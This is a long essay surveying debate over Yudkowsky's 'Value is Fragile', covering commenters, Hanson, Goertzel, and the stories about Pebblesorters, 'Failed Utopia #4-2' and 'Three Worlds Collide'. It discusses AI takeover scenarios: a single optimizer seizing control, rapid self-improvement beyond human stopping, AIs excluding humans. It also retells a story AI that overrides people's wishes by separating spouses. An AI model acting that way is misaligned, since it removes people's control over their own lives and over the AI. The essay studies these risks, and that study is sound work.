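Yudkowsky did not think boredom was unique to humans. In the comments he gave an evolved alien species a medium chance of sharing the human kind, and a paperclip maximizer a low one. The argument from competition also needs competitors, and his case concerns a single mind that has none. The commenter who compared the animals accepted that Yudkowsky's claim applied fully to an AI that gained control too quickly for anyone to compete with it. (Whether competition would also preserve other things people care about is a separate question.)

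### Needing information and wanting something new

One reader asked whether Tyler's claim was like saying that efficient optimizers experience hunger whenever they need to eat to live. Tyler answered that he meant only the behaviour, and that it did not matter whether such creatures feel bored. He was right as far as predicting what a machine will do. But two machines with different goals can behave alike for a long time, and they will stop doing so when they have enough knowledge.

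A gambler who is told exactly what every machine pays has no more reason to explore, because he explored only to find that out. But a listener who knows two songs perfectly can still have a reason to switch between them, because her enjoyment of a song declines as she repeats it. Suppose she rates one song at 10 and the other at 7, and her enjoyment of a song falls by 1 each time she hears it. After four plays the first song has dropped to 6, so she switches to the second. If her enjoyment recovers after a rest, as one commenter said of strawberries, she will go back and forth between the two songs forever.

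Another commenter proposed that evolution may have favoured boredom in humans because it led to useful discoveries, but that people find it unpleasant in itself, whether or not there is anything left to discover. Boredom can also interfere with other goals. For example, a professional poker player on a year-long losing streak may still be playing the best known strategy, and acting on a wish for change would only make the results worse. An efficient mind would keep to the strategy without effort.

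Designers could give an AI a goal that rewards discovery, so that it had a reason to avoid repetition even with nothing useful left to learn. That would still support Yudkowsky's point, because the designers would have had to put the value in. They would also have to specify what counts as new. Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress was one attempt, but Yudkowsky's box of encrypted digits would satisfy it endlessly with material that people would find monotonous. Aliens who counted a change of pixel colour as novelty would never be bored, though most of their civilisation would look repetitive to us. A standard that treats too many things as the same causes the opposite problem, because aliens who tired of things much faster than we do would never play any game long enough to get good at it.

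The mind in Yudkowsky's example raises a further difficulty, because it is supposed to keep nearly all the other human values. If it still wants to make real discoveries, it can't keep making the same one, since it would already know the answer. In the 2011 interview he described a version that avoids this problem, in which the AI builds civilisations full of minds, all having the most exciting experience possible. Each mind could make the discovery for the first time, and none would need to be bored. Someone who objects to that future has to care about variety across the universe as well as within a life.

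## Whether a future without human values could still be good

The critic who calls boredom a universal value expects any successful mind to have it. Another critic, in the Read the Sequences version of "Value is Fragile", wouldn't mind if human values disappeared. This critic imagines a galaxy full of beings who are nothing like us but find great interest in their own goals, and thinks it bigoted to bind the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky calls this attitude cosmopolitan because people who hold it want to be citizens of the cosmos.

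### The wish for strange worlds

Yudkowsky would welcome such a galaxy. He thinks that if things go right, the future will contain beings who enjoy things he can't imagine, trade goods he wouldn't recognise and lead lives he could never understand. He disagrees with the critic about how that future would come about. The wish for a wonderful and mysterious universe is itself a value that some humans have, and it affects the future only if somebody who has it acts on it. A paperclip maximizer lacks this wish, so it has no reason to leave room for other ways of life.

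Yudkowsky also thinks cosmopolitans want more than they realise. When they picture a strange galaxy, they imagine inhabitants who are conscious, enjoy their lives, do more than repeat one experience, and learn, discover and choose freely. They don't think of an unconscious machine that turns every star into paperclips, though that would be strange too. If they would object to such a future, they are judging it by standards that he thinks exist in human brains but not in every possible mind.

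A cosmopolitan might answer that people have often improved their morals by dropping old rules. Yudkowsky replies that they dropped each rule because of some higher one. For example, someone who stops thinking that foreigners matter less may do so because she thinks suffering matters wherever it happens. A mind with no human standards would have no way to judge which changes were improvements, and Yudkowsky calls the likely result "moral noise".

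This is a good reply to anyone who would mind the paperclips, but some of Yudkowsky's readers minded them less than he expected. One thought that a few paperclip maximizers from different galaxies, each with a slightly different idea of a paperclip, might be quite interesting, but still sided with people against them. Another asked how a machine that had mastered nuclear fusion, nanotechnology and taking planets apart could be dull. Such a machine might be fascinating to watch, but nobody is left to do so in Yudkowsky's example.

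Yudkowsky sums up his reply as "No free lunch", meaning that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. This can't be true without exception, because on his own account human love and curiosity came from natural selection, which doesn't value anything.

### Whether the universe was lucky

Robin Hanson asked about this exception in the comments in January 2009. He wrote that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours, or whether good values were unlikely only at the stage after ours.

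Yudkowsky referred Hanson to *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, a July 2008 essay about how a mindless universe came to contain minds that can love. Natural selection produced those minds, but it is a cruel process that can even drive a species to extinction if the winning genes harm the species as a whole. Yudkowsky told Hanson that the outcome was a "moral miracle", though not really a miracle. The path that led to human values looks fortunate to us because we judge it by those same values.

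One reader compared this to Douglas Adams's puddle, which marvels at how well its pothole fits it. Another commenter, Roko Mijic, answered Hanson by distinguishing a species evolving our particular values from a species deciding it likes whatever values it has. The first may be very unlikely even if the second happens nearly every time.

This explains why we think well of our own history, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question of how often a different history would have led to something we would also think well of. A reader of MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* pointed out that love is universal in our species and present in many others, so it must have helped genes spread or come along with something that did. If so, selection on other planets might well have produced it too.

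Commenters on "Value is Fragile" disagreed about whether aliens would share human values. One reasoned that every evolved creature can be harmed and must have come to value protecting itself, so our values may be common, and only a designed mind would care about paperclips. Another replied that most simple organisms already resemble paperclip maximizers, except that they make copies of themselves instead of paperclips, and would have consumed everything if they could. A third expected to recognise some of an alien species' values but not the whole set, since solitary animals, carnivores or hermaphrodites would probably care about quite different things.

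Yudkowsky then rated the chances in words.

| | Evolved alien species | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom of the human kind | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

He thought aliens would probably feel pleasure and pain, because learning from rewards can evolve more easily than reasoning about consequences. He imagined a paperclip maximizer that had grown out of self-improving code or that foolish programmers had made too capable. He gave no reasons for his ratings of it.

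The chance of a good future without human values depends heavily on how many of these properties it needs. Suppose that high means 90%, medium 50% and low 10%, and that the three properties are independent. An alien species then has a 45% chance of having both pleasure and our kind of boredom, but only a 4.5% chance of having a sense of humour as well. For the paperclip maximizer, the figures are 5% and 0.5%. Even those may be too high, because having a feeling is different from wanting more of it in the world. A paperclip maximizer that enjoyed its work would redesign itself to feel nothing if that led to more paperclips.

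A reader who returned to the essay years later thought that evolved aliens were an exception to its main claim. This reader cared much less about octopuses than about people, but more about octopuses than about paperclips. Animals that feel pleasure and pain have evolved repeatedly, so a world run by another evolved species would probably not be nearly worthless. In the discussion that followed, someone argued that if humans died out and intelligent octopuses built a civilisation with art, music and science, that future would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be there to value it.

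A third reader would have given up something to have the octopus civilisation rather than none. This reader imagined humanity changing gradually over millions of years while keeping something like our values, moving into computers, and later moving back into newly designed bodies without DNA. The reader argued that if those people would still matter, biological descent can't be the reason, so octopuses who resembled us as closely should matter too. The opponent agreed that resemblance was what mattered, and replied that the future would be worth less the further humanity drifted from the opponent's current values, and that the octopuses would start far from those values.

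The third reader's argument is more convincing, at least for anyone who would also pay for the octopuses. If so, Yudkowsky's statement about "any Future" without a detailed inheritance from human morals is too broad. The reader who had started the discussion suggested a weaker claim, that the goals of AIs will probably look even more arbitrary to us than those of aliens, since natural selection will at least have shaped the aliens. The same reader wondered how much this claim would also need to be weakened if AI training resembles natural selection.

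### One optimizer or many competitors

Yudkowsky compared some of his opponents to a man who keeps thinking of reasons why a randomly chosen lottery ticket will win. He argued that only a few of the many possible goals would lead to a good future, and that a poorly aimed choice would probably miss them. One commenter objected that the claim was not properly defined without a list of possible utility functions and a way of sampling from it.

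Another commenter thought the important question was whether the future would have one optimizer or many. The commenter agreed that an optimizer that relentlessly pursued a badly chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe. But it could do that only if it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Otherwise it would face competitors, and the commenter expected the competition to produce something more complex.

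Wei Dai worked out which values would survive in each case. He sorted the values evolution gave us by the kind of mind that would probably have them.

| Minds likely to have the values | Dai's examples |
|---|---|
| All intelligent beings and optimizers | Power, resources |
| Creatures with roughly human brainpower | Boredom, knowledge |
| Creatures competing under evolution | Survival, reproduction, family |
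| The same, if they can't copy their minds | Individual identity, fear of death |
| The same, if they can't stimulate their own reward systems | Pain, pleasure |
| Creatures that reproduce sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually | Music, art, literature, humour |
| Intelligent creatures that can't directly prove what they believe | Honesty, reputation, piety |

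Two more groups covered tastes that come from a particular environment, such as a taste for salt and sugar, and tastes that come from chance, such as a taste for Mozart. Dai expected that if a single optimizer took over suddenly, only valuing power and resources would survive without special effort, but that in other futures many of the remaining values would probably survive naturally.

A later reply pointed out that this missed Yudkowsky's main point, because the survival of many values doesn't help if the whole future depends on one that is lost. Dai seems to have written the reply himself, since the next commenters joked about the benefits of answering one's past self. The reply also said that such critical values might or might not exist, but that the earlier comment had not addressed the question. Of the three things whose loss Yudkowsky described, boredom is fairly safe on Dai's list,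 and knowledge, which is close to contact with reality, is on the same line, but consciousness isn't on the list.

The commenter who had compared boredom in different animals went further and preferred competition to design. Let X be the set of value systems that could evolve among competing minds able to dominate humanity. Let Y be the set that might result if people tried to write down humanity's terminal values and fix them permanently in one machine. If *f* counts the value systems in a set that we would not find repugnant, the commenter estimated that

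*f*(X) / |X| ≫ *f*(Y) / |Y|

The commenter thought that a value system that evolves under competition is much more likely to be tolerable than one that people try to write down, and wanted researchers to find out which conditions lead to intelligence, consciousness, curiosity and affection, and then keep the future within those conditions. But the commenter gave no figures for this estimate, and the evidence concerned intelligence, which the commenter thought had never disappeared from an animal lineage. Affection might be much easier to lose. The proposal also relies heavily on human values, since somebody has to choose the conditions that favour affection and prevent the competitors from changing them.

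A balance of power may also fail to protect people if they are too weak to be part of it. In a December 2008 exchange included in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he feared even a takeoff spread across many AIs, because they could easily agree to exclude humans from their legal systems. A later commenter on LessWrong hoped that many powerful agents might all respect one another's autonomy and cooperate to protect it, whatever else they wanted. This would make their other differences much less dangerous, though the commenter wasn't sure that such respect would survive long reflection.

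### Hanson's two visions of heritage

Hanson's own picture of the future has no single optimizer. In "Two Visions of Heritage", a post of 9 December 2008, he described our inheritance as an enormous stock of innovations, produced by competition, in the design of cells and minds and in the habits of hunters, farmers and industrial workers. The innovations contain values as well as beliefs. Newer parts of the stock grow faster and replace older ones, as farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought that within a century people might live as "ems", emulations of human brains running on computers. He expected values to keep changing as they always had, and thought our main contribution would be to avoid disasters so that later generations could add to the stock.

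He also thought that some of us might survive as "ancients" at the margins of this world. Future people would not enforce laws that gave most income to a few ancients, but they would probably enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. A tiny share would be enough for the ancients, because if total income grew a trillionfold, a billionth of it would still be a thousand times what everyone on Earth combined earns today.

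Hanson contrasted this with his version of Yudkowsky's vision, in which a small team of geniuses makes a god that loves whatever they told it to love. Yudkowsky denied that this represented his views "even poorly". He asked what change of values might occur in Hanson's future, and whether there was any change Hanson would regard as a disaster. He argued that one would expect a universe in which very few agents share your utility function to contain very little that you value, so he asked what good thing Hanson expected to exist even if almost nobody wanted it for its own sake. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky wrote, we should take almost any risk to prevent that future.

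Hanson answered briefly that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change, he suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them were still alive, which did not seem terrible to him. The example is well chosen and agrees with Dai's list, in which the fear of death belongs to creatures that can't copy their minds. But many people could accept this change after hearing the reason for it. Hanson did not name a good thing that would survive without anybody valuing it, so he left Yudkowsky's hardest question unanswered.

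In 2012 Hanson answered a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the dangers of rapid growth in machine intelligence. In his reply, which a LessWrong contributor reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, he argued that their worry depends little on how artificial our descendants will be. Human generations also differ in their values, and few of us think our ancestors should have prevented us from differing from them. A reader objected that people don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. That is a real difference, but it concerns how a new generation treats the old one, and Yudkowsky's claim is also about what the new generation does afterwards.

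Hanson was less opposed to Yudkowsky's plans than the contrast between their visions suggests. When Yudkowsky asked later that month what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring that would make whoever grabbed it first invincible. He would grab it if he thought he would use it better than the next person, and he would then think very carefully and ask for advice. He agreed that somebody should plan for such a situation, and objected only that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect other important scenarios. Most of his disagreement is therefore about whether a single optimizer will ever control the future, which leaves the fragility claim largely unchallenged for a world in which one does.

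### Whose values, and which of them

A commenter named Patrick objected to Mijic's remark that a species tends to like its own values. He wrote that people like some of their evolved values at the expense of others, and that most readers of the blog would happily lose the tendency to work hardest when they have somebody to fear and hate. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the Hanson debate, asked whether Patrick would also want to lose his special care for family, friends and lovers.

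Patrick thought that people could love their friends without hating outsiders, and that hatred made cooperation between large groups even harder. He admitted that people can't find the same energy for a huge problem that has no villain. Shulman replied that these were instrumental reasons that people could address in other ways, and that giving up large parts of one's personality for practical benefits was a real sacrifice. Patrick answered that he would give up hatred for the sake of other values it kept clashing with, including rationality and a wider altruism. Another commenter told Shulman that they would gladly lose the special attachments too, because relatives are picked by the lottery of birth and falling in love changes your values whether you want it to or not.

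None of this contradicts "Value is Fragile", which relies on people's metamorals as well as their morals and so allows such revisions. But the commenters revised their morals in different directions. An AI that followed Patrick's standards would keep parents' love for their own children, while one that followed the last commenter's might not.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on the psychological unity of humankind. This reader's morality was human, but it didn't have to match a weighted sum of everybody's. A future that faithfully preserved human morals could still horrify this reader, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Yudkowsky had used the word "weirdtopia" for a future that shocks people at first and then turns out to be for the best, but this reader expected to stay horrified "for as long as I damn well please". Somebody replied that this probably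 wouldn't be very long, and that a human brain isn't competent to judge something as large as the whole future. The second claim could also weaken Yudkowsky's side, because if we can't judge a future that horrifies us, we may not be able to judge one that seems dull.

Dai doubted that even one person's values were consistent. He asked what could justify giving permanent power to a machine whose utility function was derived more or less arbitrarily from the incoherent values of whoever happens to be alive now. The usual justification is that nothing else can prevent a worthless future. Dai was not convinced that this was the only way to prevent one, or that it was feasible.

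He illustrated the difficulty with a program that chooses A when offered A or B, chooses B when offered B or C, and chooses C when offered C or A. A utility function that produced these choices would need

U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)

which is impossible, since no number is greater than itself. Tim Tyler replied that the function could depend on what is on offer, so that choosing A has high utility when the alternative is B and low utility when it is C. The function then fits the program, but by the same method one can fit a function to any behaviour whatever, including mistakes. It would tell an AI what a person does and not what she values. Dai's doubt is a problem for anyone who wants to give an AI human values, but it doesn't make a future without them any better.

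Some readers asked why anyone should be loyal to human values. One brought up the Kzinti, science-fiction aliens whose ideal world includes duels to the death and females without full minds. This reader felt that the Kzinti had a moral right to live that way, and asked whether human morality was really better than theirs. Another reader answered that it was better only in the sense that it is ours. Respect for the values of others is one of our values, but it contradicts itself if we extend it to beings who value disrespecting others, so at some point we have to put our own values first. Elsewhere on the site, a commenter remarked that the fragility of a goal is not obviously a reason to be loyal to it. This is correct, since fragility is a reason for care only if the values are worth keeping.

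### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The bluntest denial of fragility came from an insider. Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, attacked the view that anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably bring about the end of humanity. Goertzel was building such an AI himself. He had held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's institute and still advised it, but had never found a clear argument there for the Scary Idea, so he pieced one together from what he had heard and read. It has four premises:

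1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may not be good enough and will probably soon diverge from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly at the start, it will then probably not respect people's right to exist.

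Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage a machine from crushing other minds. He rejected the second. He considered human value "fairly robust" because it has changed over time, already takes many forms and will go on changing alongside AI.

History is weak evidence for this. People have changed their minds about slavery, marriage and religion, but they did so with the same kind of brain, and no society has lived without boredom or consciousness. History shows that human life can survive large changes in what people approve of, but each of Yudkowsky's three minds lacks something that all those people shared. Goertzel may also have meant, like Hanson, that he would be content with wherever the changes led, which is a view about how to judge the future and not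 about how easily things go wrong.

A LessWrong reader thought that Goertzel had misdescribed the second premise. In the reader's view, the main danger is that programmers will probably never get as far as giving an AI roughly human values, rather than that an AI with such values will drift away from them. Programmers underestimate how complex these values are, the reader thought, and will settle for crude substitutes. The argument then depends less on fragility and more on complexity, where Goertzel largely agreed with Yudkowsky. He called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and thought that people grasp it mostly through practice, empathy and remembered experience rather than through statements. He thought it might be infeasible to apply a proof of safety to real machines, because nobody knew how to turn everyday notions such as safety into a mathematically precise goal.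 He wanted to build simple AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, teach them values by interacting with them, and study their ethics before anyone decided whether to go further.

His plan also needs the third premise to be false, or at least premature. Goertzel thought that a sudden takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and that progress to that level would be somewhat gradual. If he is right about this, people will have time to correct an AI whose values are nearly right, even if value is fragile. If he is wrong about this but right that value is not fragile, an AI with nearly human values will do fairly well after a sudden takeoff, but one with a crude goal will be as dangerous as Yudkowsky feared.

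## Stories of failed utopias and alien moralities

Yudkowsky also put his claims about value into three stories, published between August 2008 and February 2009. In each, he altered or removed something people care about and left readers to judge the result, and their judgements differed widely.

### The Pebblesorters

The species in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* cares only about building pebble heaps of the correct size and scattering incorrect ones. Its members can't explain what makes a heap correct. They have long agreed that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. A leader called Biko once declared 91 correct, but later generations decided he was wrong and scattered even his original heap of 91 different gemstones. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

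The correct sizes are the prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Biko's 91 is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is 19 × 103. Yudkowsky never mentions primes in the story, and one reader noticed the pattern only after seeing another reader's comment. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, which dates the story to 10 August 2008, describes a society that doesn't understand its own values.

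The Pebblesorters are about to build an AI. A few philosophers warn that it might favour heaps of 8, but most people find this absurd, since a mind that stupid could not be a threat. They think that even an AI programmed by Biko to build heaps of 91 would eventually see its mistake and rewrite its utility function. History seems to support them. Better-educated civilisations have agreed about ever larger heaps, while the Pebblesorters' nearest animal relatives only make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally, wrongly, 9.

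All of the heap-builders already wanted correct heaps, and intelligence only helped them find out which heaps were correct. Human readers can easily tell that 8 is not prime but feel no urge to build a heap of 7. One commenter argued that an AI told to make "correct" heaps would soon discover the rule. Another asked in reply whether the first commenter, who knew the rule, now planned to spend a lifetime sorting pebbles.

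The parable illustrates complexity much less well. A line or two of code can test a heap by dividing its size by every smaller number from 2 upwards, so the Pebblesorters' values are about as simple as a paperclip maximizer's. One reader pointed out that if the Pebblesorters had found the pattern, they could have programmed it into the AI and stopped fighting. Another found the comparison strained because human morality is presumably far more complicated. The story even gives some reason to doubt the complexity claim, because a historian who studied the Pebblesorters' wars and relics without thinking of primes might wrongly conclude that their values were accidents with no short description.

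A reader also objected that the Pebblesorters disagree only because they are bad at arithmetic. They all apply the same standard, and the reader doubted that humans share one, even unconsciously.

Other readers wondered what coherent extrapolated volition would do for such a species. One thought the resulting AI would have to sort pebbles and took this as a sign that the method could go badly wrong, while another thought it would mean the method was working. Someone else remarked that the AI would break up our planet to make a heap with a prime number of pieces. It might not spare the Pebblesorters either. Their philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat or mate is to sort pebbles, so an AI that agreed would have no reason to keep them alive once machines sorted better.

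One commenter imagined the Pebblesorters building an AI that worked perfectly. It recommended a heap of 108,301 pebbles, which is a prime number, and their legislatures argued about it for ten years because the number looked so strange.

### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky expected people to have similar trouble recognising a good future. In the essay summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary*, he distinguishes a utopia, which is reassuring and dull, from a "eutopia", a world that really is better and would therefore frighten us. He suggests imagining a better world in which you would be out of place. When he tried this himself, he realised he had designed all his old proposals to sound safe. He adds that most frightening futures are just bad, so a reader can't tell from fear alone whether a future is good or bad.

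This essay belongs to Fun Theory, a series from December 2008 and January 2009 about what people would do, and enjoy doing, once they no longer had to struggle against poverty, disease and death. The series also includes his essay on boredom. Holden Karnofsky observes in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that people hardly ever describe or debate futures much better than the present, and give far more attention to dystopias.

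Yudkowsky sets out several requirements for a good future. People enjoy games because games are difficult, so he wants the future to offer better challenges that teach people something new, rather than leave them with nothing to do. He also wants people to steer their own lives, which they could not do if a superintelligence arranged every event for their benefit. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a rich and peaceful civilisation in which vastly intelligent machines make most of the important decisions, and Yudkowsky thinks the human characters lose something as a result. In another essay he asks whether a life without pain could contain a story worth telling.

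These requirements support the complexity claim in one respect, because they limit one another. A designer who wanted people to face challenges would have to know which ones they would find rewarding and which would merely hurt them. The requirements are weaker evidence for fragility. Banks's human characters have friends, adventures and very long lives, and many of his readers would probably choose to live in the Culture. Even if being far surpassed by machines is a loss, it does not leave a future nearly worthless.

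### A utopia with 107 exceptions

Another essay in the series, "Interpersonal Entanglement", is about how people matter to one another. Yudkowsky worried that if everyone had an artificial partner made to order, real men and women would have less and less to do with each other. "Failed Utopia #4-2", published in January 2009, is a short story about the same problem.

A married man wakes up on Mars beside the most beautiful woman he has ever met. An AI in the form of a withered figure explains that it has sent the men to Mars and the women to Venus and created ideal partners for all of them. Its programmer told it to make people happy, subject to 107 exceptions. One exception barred it from altering people's minds, so it separated husbands and wives instead of making them more compatible. The AI knows that people would have wanted different instructions if they had understood the consequences,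 but it was not programmed to care. Another exception requires it to die once 90% of humanity wants it dead, which it expects to happen soon.

The 107 exceptions are like the patches that the user of the Outcome Pump adds to a wish, but the exceptions mostly work. The AI doesn't kill anyone, rewire anyone's brain or put anyone in an experience machine. But the man loses his wife and has no say in the matter. A reader who thinks he has lost something, even if he will be happier with his new partner, agrees with Yudkowsky that people want more than happiness.

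This future isn't necessarily close to worthless, since people on both planets can still fall in love, make discoveries and tell jokes. The story fits the fragility claim much less well than it fits the looser claim on LessWrong's older wiki page, which is only about unacceptable results.

Some readers said the story's world sounded like a very good utopia. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he would probably press a button to exchange our world for it, because people are dying in ours and the exchange would allow more time to build a better AI. He thought a careless programmer was unlikely to do so well, and expected that most would kill everybody. In his view, then, the utopia is a failure only compared with what an AI could have achieved.

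One critic complained that even a five-year-old would have asked about friends who are girls. The hero never mentions a woman he works with, plays board games with or meets at hockey, so women appear in the story only as lovers. Others answered that the plot lasts perhaps ten minutes and that the AI's solution is supposed to be a failure. One suggested that the AI would ask the five-year-old whether he would miss friends he had never met. The criticism still matters to the thought experiment, because the AI also separates mothers from sons, brothers from sisters and colleagues from one another. Readers who liked the arrangement might have liked it less if Yudkowsky had shown them those losses.

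### Three species at an exploded star

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, the attempt to explain what morality is without appealing to anything outside the natural world. He published it in eight parts, beginning on 30 January 2009. In the story, AI has never worked, but people travel between stars through wormholes. A human ship investigating an exploded star meets two alien species there.

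*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* describes the first species, crystalline creatures who may produce a hundred offspring each and eat all but about one of them, when the children are old enough to talk and beg for their lives. The ship's psychologist works out that the aliens' ancestors took up farming very early and kept all the tribe's young in one pen, but could not feed so many. Each parent still gained by having more children, because more of its own would survive. The tribe as a whole did better if the adults ate most of the young, so it punished anyone who hid a child. Honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of the same emotions, and the aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". By the time they had the technology to limit births, they didn't want to use it.

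One reader calculated how much suffering this involves. Each adult eats about ten children a year, and each child takes about a month to die inside the adult's body. At any moment there are therefore about 0.83 (10/12) dying children for every adult, so nearly half of the species is dying.

The Babyeaters, as the crew calls them, are admirable in other ways. They are honest and cooperative, and they have had no wars since they finished adopting the scientific method. In their last war, however, the supporters of science killed everyone who opposed it. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, was struck by how hard the crew finds it to say why eating babies is wrong.

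The Babyeaters try to persuade the humans to join them by arguing that producing many children and eating most of them speeds up evolution, which should appeal to any species that wants to survive. But the humans notice that the Babyeaters have never tried producing thousands of children instead of hundreds, as their argument implies they should, and that they were eating their young for millions of years before they knew what evolution was. The Babyeaters started from their conclusion and looked for a premise to support it, the same mistake Yudkowsky had found in people who offered him a single moral principle for an AI.

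The second species, the Superhappies, has abolished its own pain. They exchange thoughts and genetic material by having sex, and they feel what others feel, so the suffering of any creature they meet distresses them. Most of the crew want to stop the Babyeaters because the children never agreed to be eaten. The Superhappies likewise want to stop human parents because human children never agreed to bodily pain, embarrassment or heartbreak.

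The Superhappies have far more advanced technology than the other two species, and they propose to change all three. Humans would no longer feel pain, embarrassment or romantic misery. For the Babyeaters' sake, humans and Superhappies would both produce extra infants and eat most of them just before they became conscious. The Superhappies would also learn to make art and jokes for the humans' sake. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies decide to change them anyway.

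### The two endings

At this point Yudkowsky told his readers that he had written two endings and would post both. The second would count as the true ending only if somebody suggested it in the comments before he posted the first, which several readers did.

The first ending appeared on 4 February. As *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* summarises it, humanity accepts the Superhappies' bargain. Crowds fill the streets of Earth, waiting for their sorrows to end.

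In the second, the "True Ending", the officer responsible for guarding the crew's sanity stuns the ship's commander, who would have kept his promise to the Superhappies. The only known route to Earth passes through Huygens, a system of 15 billion people, and blowing up its star would close the route for good. The ship gives Huygens less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the children. Then the crew destroys the star, and the pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

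The crew sacrifices a huge number of lives so that humans can keep pain and embarrassment, but they need not think that humanity would be nearly worthless without those feelings. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky never gives the total population, and suggested that it might be 15 trillion, in which case the explosion kills at most one person in a thousand. If we add up the value of the lives of everyone now alive, the crew is right as long as the bargain would have reduced the value of each life by more than about a thousandth. Someone could therefore side with the crew and still think that the changed humans would keep 99% of what makes their lives good. If there were only 30 billion people, half of them in Huygens, the crew would be right only if the bargain took away more than half the value of each life.

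### Readers who sided with the Superhappies

Many readers preferred the first ending. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about storytelling, argues that Yudkowsky undermined his own message, because the Superhappies have friends, create new things and explore the universe, so the usual objections to a life of pure pleasure don't apply to them. A commenter on the story asked what humans would be giving up, since they would feel no disgust at eating the infants and nobody would be hurt. Another called Yudkowsky's humans fanatical masochists. A third would have turned down the changes if the Superhappies had offered them as a gift, but could not see how anyone could prefer the deaths of 15 billion people to accepting them.

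Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the Superhappies to be as nice as an alien species could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. They were so nice, he said, that some of his readers agreed with them.

That reply is awkward for him, because the readers who agreed were human. If some of them would still accept the bargain after careful thought, the Superhappies are not opposed to those readers' values. Perhaps people differ about how much pain and embarrassment matter, as Carlsmith's friends differ from him about the experience machine. If so, "human values" would refer to several related sets of values.

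This doesn't refute the fragility claim, because the story doesn't test it. In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky's examples of values whose loss would be fatal were boredom, contact with reality and consciousness. People who accept the Superhappies' bargain keep consciousness and contact with reality, and its terms don't require them to repeat one experience for ever. Yudkowsky never said that every loss was fatal, so readers' willingness or refusal to give up heartbreak neither contradicts nor supports his claim.

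The refusals are also hard to interpret. One reader objected that the Superhappies were giving an order, not offering a compromise, and would have objected to this whatever the terms. Another would accept only with a guarantee that removing pain would not damage the rest of human development. Others worried about the precedent. If people gave up half the weight of their existing values each time they met a new species, less than a thousandth of that weight would be left after ten meetings. Someone could refuse for any of these reasons and still think a painless life would be just as good.

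A better test would be to ask people who had never felt embarrassment or heartbreak whether they wanted to, just as reversing the question was a better test for the experience machine. If most said no, attachment to the familiar may explain much of the refusal in the comments, though it might also explain their answers.

### What invented cases can prove

If intelligence and cooperation logically guaranteed a morality like ours, the description of the Babyeaters would contain a contradiction, and it doesn't seem to. A story can show this without being realistic. When one reader complained that the Pebblesorters were implausible because they had computers but had not noticed prime numbers, another replied that a thought experiment only has to test our judgements.

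But an implausible story doesn't help us estimate probabilities. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had needed baby-eating aliens for his plot and wrote the evolutionary explanation afterwards. He had tried not to include anything that evolution could not produce, and he mentioned real experiments in which selection for small populations led to cannibalism. At best, this shows that the Babyeaters are possible. It doesn't show how many species would turn out like them, or how many AI projects would end like the one in "Failed Utopia #4-2". One reader called that story dramatic but unrealistic, and wondered why designers would not test a utility function before giving it control of the world.

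Readers' reactions are some evidence about human values, since we can study those values only through what people want and approve of. But readers of a story are giving a first reaction to events the author selected. One reader of "Three Worlds Collide" noticed that they agreed with Yudkowsky more after finishing it and took this as a sign of manipulation, because philosophy presented as fiction seemed to affect people strongly even when the fiction wasn't very good. Readers might judge the bargain differently after a year of discussion or after meeting contented people who had accepted it, much as the Pebblesorters changed their minds about 91 after centuries.

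Stories probably also make other minds seem less strange than they would be. Writers can hardly avoid this, because readers have to be able to follow the plot. In the novella, nearly all the aliens in the Babyeaters' own science fiction eat their children too. One commenter thought that if a fairly similar group of readers could disagree so much about the endings, real aliens might be far more alien than any in the novella, since we can understand nearly all of those aliens' values.

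## The restatements for academic readers, 2011–2012

Most of the arguments discussed so far come from blog essays, comments and stories. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers associated with the Singularity Institute rewrote them for conference proceedings and an academic book, whose readers would expect references and some evidence.

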